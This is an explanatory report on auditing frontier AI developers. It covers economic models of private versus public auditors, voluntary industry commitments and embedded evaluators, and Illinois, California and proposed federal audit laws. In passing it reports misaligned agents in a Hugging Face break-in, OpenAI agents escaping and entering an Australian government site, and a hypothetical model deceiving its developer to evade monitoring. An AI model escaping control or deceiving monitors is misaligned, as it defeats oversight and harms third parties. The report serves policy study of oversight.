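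The top row shows why some auditors still become complacent. If every company is safe, an auditor that spends nothing on tools keeps the whole payment. Standards slip until some companies notice and start taking risks again.

Bova et al. also compare this market with a government regulator that is equally good at catching unsafe companies. The government prevents more unsafe behaviour, eliminating it throughout the dilemma zone. The private market does better overall only because the government also slows companies down when the risk is low and speed would benefit society. Private auditors stop investing when they cannot deter companies, and in low-risk cases this failure is useful because it lets companies move quickly.

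The advantage of private auditors in this model depends on one's view of the risk. Bova et al. find that overregulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large enough. Someone who expects frontier AI to threaten millions of people should therefore see little advantage in private auditors who sometimes give up, unless they catch more than government would. This comparison assumes that private auditors and government are equally skilled, so it cannot show whether private auditors would catch more.

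The modeled industry is also larger than the real one, and the payments reduced risk less with 10 AI companies than with 50. The model leaves out collusion and competition between auditors for clients, both of which could make matters worse. The vigilant payment works only if government can find out for itself when an auditor has missed something.

### Would government have to repeat the work?

Thomas turns this last point into an objection to regulatory markets. He argues that to know whether a private regulator's results are valid, the public expert group would have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the regulators' work. He would rather have the Forum carry out the audits itself, or hire auditors and give them procedures to follow, since it is easier to check whether someone followed a procedure than whether their results are valid.

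Defenders of regulatory markets can reply that government could check private regulators without repeating all their work. Hadfield and Clark suggest that government could examine random samples of a bank's transactions, or try to break into systems that a private regulator has approved. Competing regulators would also have a reason to expose a rival that wins clients by cheating. If one regulator cleared a model and another soon got it to explain how to make a toxin, government would know that something had gone wrong.

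Sampling works less well when there are few models and one miss could be disastrous. A bank makes millions of transactions, and an inspector who looks at a thousand can estimate how many are bad. A dozen developers release far fewer models, and a government that tests a third of them may miss the dangerous one. The government would probably want to test all the most capable models for the worst risks, which would bring back much of the duplication.

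Thomas's alternative has a similar difficulty. An auditor can follow a procedure perfectly and still miss the danger if the procedure is flawed, so somebody has to know enough to notice the flaw. In his design, the Forum would be responsible for this first, followed by the supervising agency, which must judge whether the Forum's rules are good enough. The agency might run fewer tests than the expert group in a regulatory market, but it would need people who could run them.

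### The case for public auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who audits what in nine existing systems. Eight are American: aviation, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's oversight of large online platforms.

One study of auditing systems in several industries scored each system on how uncertain its risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies help write the audit, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, where the potential harm is smaller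 and there are far too many products for one agency, private auditors do most of the work and public bodies check the auditors.

From this, Stein and colleagues derive a procedure for choosing AI auditors. One first assesses how critical an audit is, then identifies who has or could build the staff, skills and access to do it, and then picks a suitable auditor. They conclude that public bodies, or experts appointed by those bodies, should directly run the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings or reveal how to misuse it. Private firms under public oversight could review a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that require only querying the model.

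The study describes how countries divide the work but does not measure whether the division makes anyone safer. An agency can be formally in charge while the company does much of the checking. Aviation, for example, scores near the top for public involvement, yet Hadfield and Clark use the Boeing crashes as a warning about an agency that relied too heavily on the manufacturer.

Brundage and colleagues give private auditors a larger role, under public oversight. They are concerned about abstraction errors, which is a reason not to have a public institute test the model while a private firm reviews the company, since each may assume the other has checked which version was tested. But the institute could pass its results to a lead auditor, if the auditor is allowed to see them. The auditor might need a security clearance to see results on biological and cyber weapons.

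Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains a high-risk industry with few developers. They scaled the staff of other regulators to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion. Scaling from aviation gives 600 to 900 people, and scaling from medical devices gives 100 to 200. Scaling from nuclear cybersecurity, which has an actual staff of only about 40, gives 1,250 to 2,000. They call these rough first estimates, and the results do vary widely.

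## What have AI companies agreed to do voluntarily?

In September 2026, six large American AI companies promised the White House that outside auditors would check their safety controls. The promise has no legal force, and the companies choose their own auditors. Earlier in the year, leaders of some of these companies had proposed schemes that gave government a larger role.

### Proposals from June to September 2026

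OpenAI published the most detailed one, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that this was the day after a White House executive order on AI and the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. The plan is for a federal law, so it commits OpenAI to nothing unless Congress acts. Large frontier developers would have to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law and follow their own safety frameworks. These would be compliance audits, in the terms used earlier.

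OpenAI proposed giving the technical work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. CAISI would certify private assessors, who would periodically examine a developer's security, its internal use of new models, and its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors. Eventually CAISI would also test the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The SEC, by contrast, can reject a FINRA rule if it acts in time.

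OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability and wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. It also wrote that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments".

In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he expected most of its money to come from the industry, because it would need top engineers and a great deal of computing power. He wanted it to have US government backing, as either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

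The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure within six to twelve months.

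Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. It would give them lasting access like that of its employees, whatever its competitors did, so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He thought the rest of the plan depended on this step, since no company can trust a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody can check it.

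Altman said OpenAI would also adopt such evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's position is that each company should take responsibility for its own products.

### The planned standards body

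By late September, the three companies had a provisional name for their body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch.

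Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA would set guidelines for reporting incidents, work out what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice, support outside organisations that test models before release, and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests itself. Some members wanted it to because they thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

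The companies had wanted federal oversight at first, but the White House told them to find consensus within the industry before the government got involved, and the partnership stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the body, SAFA, as modelled on FINRA. Without an agency above it, though, SAFA would not be audited self-regulation in the 1994 sense, because nobody could overrule its rules or enforce them if SAFA did not.

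The field is also small. The possible scientific advisers reportedly included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. If Barnes became an adviser, she would be advising the body that decides whether METR is qualified.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump met technology executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The National Law Review describes its four layers of controls and audits. In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for putting these layers in place. The dates are in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

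| Layer | What each company should do | First dates |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to computer systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
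| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the reports of the internal team and the outsider, and ensure that the company deals with the problems | Hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

At Tarn, the invented developer, the controls would include its biology tests and the filters on its product. A separate team of employees would check that these worked. An outside firm would then look for problems that Tarn's staff had missed, and a committee of Tarn's directors would read the reports. The National Law Review points out that banks and public companies have long managed risk this way. Involving directors could help, because a manager who wants to release a model on time may be tempted to play down a bad report.

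The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but they have not yet agreed on one, and under the accord controls need only be "robust". An auditor assessing whether Tarn's filters work as intended has to start from what Tarn intended. If Tarn meant the filters to stop only the crudest requests for help with a weapon, they could work perfectly and still leave the public in danger. The minimum standards due in January may help, but the White House statement describes them as "internal" and sets the date for hiring an auditor a month earlier.

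The signatories did not define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One developer might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would probably gain business from the minimum qualifications and quality reviews she recommends. Her examples are still sound, and the phrase "auditor or evaluator" is even broader than she suggests, since it could cover a firm that reviews documents or one that tests filters by attacking them.

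The accord also sets no minimum for the outsider's access to models, records or staff, and it does not require companies to publish the reports. The board committee must make sure that the company deals with problems, but the accord does not require the company to hold back a model while it does so. Of the jobs described earlier, the accord covers testing, analysis of evidence and some monitoring, but it does not assign anyone to certify models, punish companies or oversee the auditors.

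Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The December dates put some pressure on the companies, since a missed deadline is easier to notice than a control that is not robust. But the White House statement says only that companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, and LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a date. LaCasse also describes the Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed in Britain around the same time. Those ten principles are even more general, covering topics such as human dignity and the environment, and it is unclear whether they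 bind anyone.

### Which evaluators have contracts?

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

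Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture from the six evaluators because they may also work with its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share details when there is a strong enough reason. The evaluators cannot share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

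METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Donors fund it, and they committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR therefore doesn't depend on a client's fees, as an audit firm might, although it still depends on Anthropic for access.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

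- Evaluators with the least access carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- A middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
- METR has employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

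Anthropic is also preparing to work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held talks with Hugging Face. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially independent of it. Faculty may not meet that standard, since Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware.

These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on. In November, OpenAI reached its own agreement with Apollo Research, described earlier.

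It is too early to know how much the METR team will find. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that six people will struggle even to read the documents a frontier developer produces, let alone design their own tests. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Both of their companies sell security services, but Krell's objection is about the team's size relative to its workload, and it would be easy to check whether his proposed remedy, adding evaluators as models become more capable, had been adopted.

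### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believed he was really fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and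 he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In an open letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns, but declined to argue the case in public. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three were accused of sharing confidential information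 with an outside AI safety organisation.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers allegedly shared. Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI's later contract with Apollo shows that it still works with outside assessors, but not whether it has pulled back from METR. Whichever account is right, the episode is a problem for any audit that relies on interviews, because employees who are unsure what counts as leaking have good reason to tell evaluators little.

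The accord does not protect such an employee. OpenAI's June plan would protect staff who report serious concerns to company leaders, regulators or "other appropriate authorities", a phrase that may or may not cover a private auditor. A week after the three published their letter, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately. That would help, provided the company also told its staff in writing what they may discuss.

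### Is a voluntary scheme better than none?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord qualified approval. It likes the accord's flexibility and that developers can choose an auditor without government licensing. It also thinks the promises could have some force, since a federal agency might punish a company for breaking promises it made publicly. But Cato complains that the government's powers are undefined. A company cannot know who will decide whether its controls are robust, or whether a good audit will protect it from legal action, and Cato fears that this leaves the administration free to punish companies with little justification. It also notes that a new developer does not have to sign, and that small companies had no say in rules that may later apply to them.

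Others object to the industry judging its own work at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and questions whether the industry should police itself. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks the risks will fall only with legal liability, regulation and a change in the incentives that drive developers to race. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for binding international rules, according to CNA, while the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel".

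A voluntary scheme might also prevent a binding one. Legislators who see companies hiring auditors may feel less need to act, and companies can cite the audits when they oppose stricter rules. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. Tam, in *United States*, describes an administration that prefers voluntary safeguards, while bills for mandatory audits have yet to pass. This is consistent with the worry but does not prove it, because Congress was deadlocked before the companies signed anything.

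The usual reply to critics is that having some standard soon is better than having none. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards while legislation is being developed. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text says it may "make sense to codify these steps" later. The reply is convincing as long as the companies pursue both standards and legislation. METR's staff are already inside Anthropic, and waiting for Congress would have delayed that. If a company later cited its evaluators as a reason not to pass a law, the critics would have been right about that company.

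So far, Anthropic has kept asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and the pace of development generally. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents these as a minimum and opposes broadly overriding state laws. OpenAI's June plan would override state laws on frontier safety. This disagreement may matter more than the accord, which leaves every state law in force. A weak federal law that copied the accord and overrode state laws could remove existing binding rules.

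Australia is planning a law despite the companies' voluntary promises, which were made to Washington. On 10 November, six weeks after the accord, its government announced that it would legislate for independent evaluations, incident reports and a regulator with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Australia had its own reason to act, because OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website there. The government has not yet published a draft.

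## What do the laws and bills on AI audits require?

Illinois is the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require more than either state. Each large developer would have to hire an auditor to check whether it followed its own framework, and the largest would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

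| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, annual audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed 6 July 2026 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| Who needs an audit | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Nobody | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
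| What it covers | Following the framework and publishing required documents | Controls needed to comply with state law | Following the framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Who may do it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An auditor on the state register | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
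| How often | Every year | No set interval | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | The audited company | The public and officials, with redactions | The Commerce Department in full, the public with redactions |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | One year after enactment | One year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets a licence |

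### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them.

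The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A flattering model like the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would fall outside this definition.

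From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an auditor every year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to hire its first auditor. Because the framework and audit duties begin on the same day and the law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, the first reports with much information about compliance may not appear until 2029.

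Under the Illinois Act, the auditor examines compliance with only one section, which requires the developer to follow its framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and avoid materially false statements about any of this. The audit does not cover the sections on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) both describe the audit more broadly than the text does, as a check on compliance with the whole Act.

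For this compliance audit, the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. Illinois does not license or approve auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

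The developer must give the auditor all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may forbid the auditor to take notes or copies and may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The law does not mention interviews with staff or access to the models themselves. It protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state officials, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but does not list the auditor among these recipients.

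The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it explains what kind of material it removed and why. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may keep the redactions in place for them too. An attorney general might therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important evidence.

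Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking these rules. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done, failing to publish a required document, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, though it may describe one. Even for a company with annual revenue of only $500 million, the maximum penalty is 0.6 per cent of that revenue, so a large developer may worry more about publicity than about the fine. The emergency management agency can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for failing to file a required statement about its ownership and contacts, or for leaving false information in it.

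Illinois can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires incident reports and independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then meet Illinois's requirements by complying with the designated federal rules. If it chooses this route and breaks the federal rules, it also violates the Illinois Act.

### California's rules for auditors

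California and New York already have frontier safety laws, which Latham & Watkins compare with the Illinois Act. Both require a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but neither requires an audit.

California's SB 813 started out as something more ambitious. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records its successive versions, the first of which concerned how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Legislators replaced that text with a plan for AI, which then changed several times:

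1. The attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could use the certificate as a complete defence in court.
2. The certificate would only create a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.
3. A new state commission would designate the private organisations, by now called IVOs, and the presumption disappeared.
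4. The commission disappeared as well, and its remaining tasks went to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency.

The governor signed the fourth version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. That version does not create a commission or protect developers from lawsuits, though some accounts still describe the bill as doing so. Other accounts incorrectly say that the bill failed.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has staff with enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office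 of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored it and describes the framework as voluntary.

No developer has to use an IVO. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and governance, but not on the developers it has assessed. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. Only a state designation remains of the original plan, and it may help developers choose an auditor or persuade a court or customer that the auditor was competent.

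The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter, but it regulates auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. To register, auditors must list the California laws under which they work, any accreditations they hold, and the procedures and standards they apply. They do not have to pass an examination or show the agency that their methods work, so registration is much less demanding than licensing.

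Registered auditors may not audit their own work. This rule would have stopped the firm that designed Tarn's filters from certifying them. Nor may they assign an auditor who, in the previous 12 months, had a responsible role at the client in the area under audit. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version forbids them to seek or accept one only during the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

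Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards count as meeting the independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accounting firms therefore don't have to follow a second set of independence rules, but their standards come from a profession that mostly checks financial statements.

Legislators also changed what counts as a covered audit. In a version of SB 813 that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in mid-2026, the term included checking whether an AI model itself complied with state law or met an advanced safety standard. In both enacted laws, it means assessing the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply. An auditor can do this by reviewing documents and procedures, without testing the model. The audit report must list the work's limitations, including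 any evidence or access the auditor lacked. The report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

Other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia's legislature told its technology commission to study how the state could license IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Connecticut has provided for a pilot with up to five IVOs.

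### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write detailed regulations and license independent verification organizations (IVOs). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a dangerous model.

Every developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to register, publish a framework, undergo the annual audit, and send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Very large developers would have to do all this and retain an IVO.

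The federal thresholds would cover some companies that the Illinois thresholds do not. A developer that spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million would be large under the federal bill but too small for the Illinois audit. A company that spent billions before selling anything would not need an audit under either, although the federal incident reports and emergency powers would still apply. The Under Secretary could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them, so if better techniques let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

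The two measures also define a safety incident differently. Suppose an agent running on Tarn 3 escapes Tarn's control and breaks into another company's computers, but nobody gets hurt. Tarn would have to report this under the FRONTIER Act, which covers any loss of control of the model. In Illinois, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Tarn would therefore not have to report the incident there unless the model had also deceived Tarn to get around Tarn's monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

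The federal annual audit otherwise closely follows the one in Illinois, with two improvements. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so developers could not write them entirely as they pleased. The auditor would also have a right to timely access to personnel and systems as well as records. However, the bill as introduced has no whistleblower protection, which could make access to personnel less useful.

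### How an IVO would assess a developer

An applicant for an IVO licence would have to submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

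The IVO would carry out what earlier sections called an adequacy assessment, judging whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An IVO would therefore have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers. Read literally, the definition could allow a model with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe to pass if its anticipated benefits were large enough. The bill sets no upper limit on the risk, though the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments might narrow the IVOs' discretion.

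If Tarn were a very large developer, each assessment would work as follows:

1. The IVO sends its report to Tarn and the Under Secretary at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, Tarn tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives Tarn a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Tarn sends the main findings and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

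The government would receive the report at the same time as Tarn, so Tarn could not suppress it or negotiate its wording after seeing it. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could also demand the unredacted report and supporting evidence, which Illinois officials cannot do.

But the bill itself does not oblige Tarn to make the corrections. Tarn could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or misleading the government about the results, yet it could openly reject the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's regulations might require the corrections, since they have to specify when corrective action is mandatory. Otherwise the government would have to show that the danger was imminent before it could make Tarn act.

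Between regular reports, an IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of finding that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held, perhaps because the model had gained new abilities. It would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it determined that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or to check that another IVO's findings were reproducible.

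The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the benchmark. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make. This would give an IVO a strong reason to record problems and recommended corrections in writing. The threat of lawsuits would add little to that incentive, because the bill makes IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. For example, a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO that had verified the model involved. The bill does not give developers this immunity.

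The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. If no organisation qualified, the largest developers would be subject only to the annual compliance audit. Because of this risk, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

### Emergency orders and state law

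The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply even before public release, which is when the OpenAI models escaped in July 2026. An order would also cover altered versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, unless it excluded them.

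The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without notice if there was no time to give it. That order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Courts could review final orders, but could review provisional ones only on constitutional claims. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

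Under the same provisions, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means. The Cato Institute complained that the White House accord leaves the government's powers undefined, and this clause would largely resolve that complaint for emergencies.

The bill as introduced would also bar states from imposing duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, and set rules for their own use of AI. California's register of auditors might also remain in force, since the clause covers duties on developers and AB 1405 places duties on auditors.

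States would lose their power to enforce these laws as soon as the federal bill was enacted, but large developers would have up to a year before they needed a federal framework or auditor. During that time, California could no longer enforce its requirement that they publish a framework and follow it.

### The proposals in December 2026

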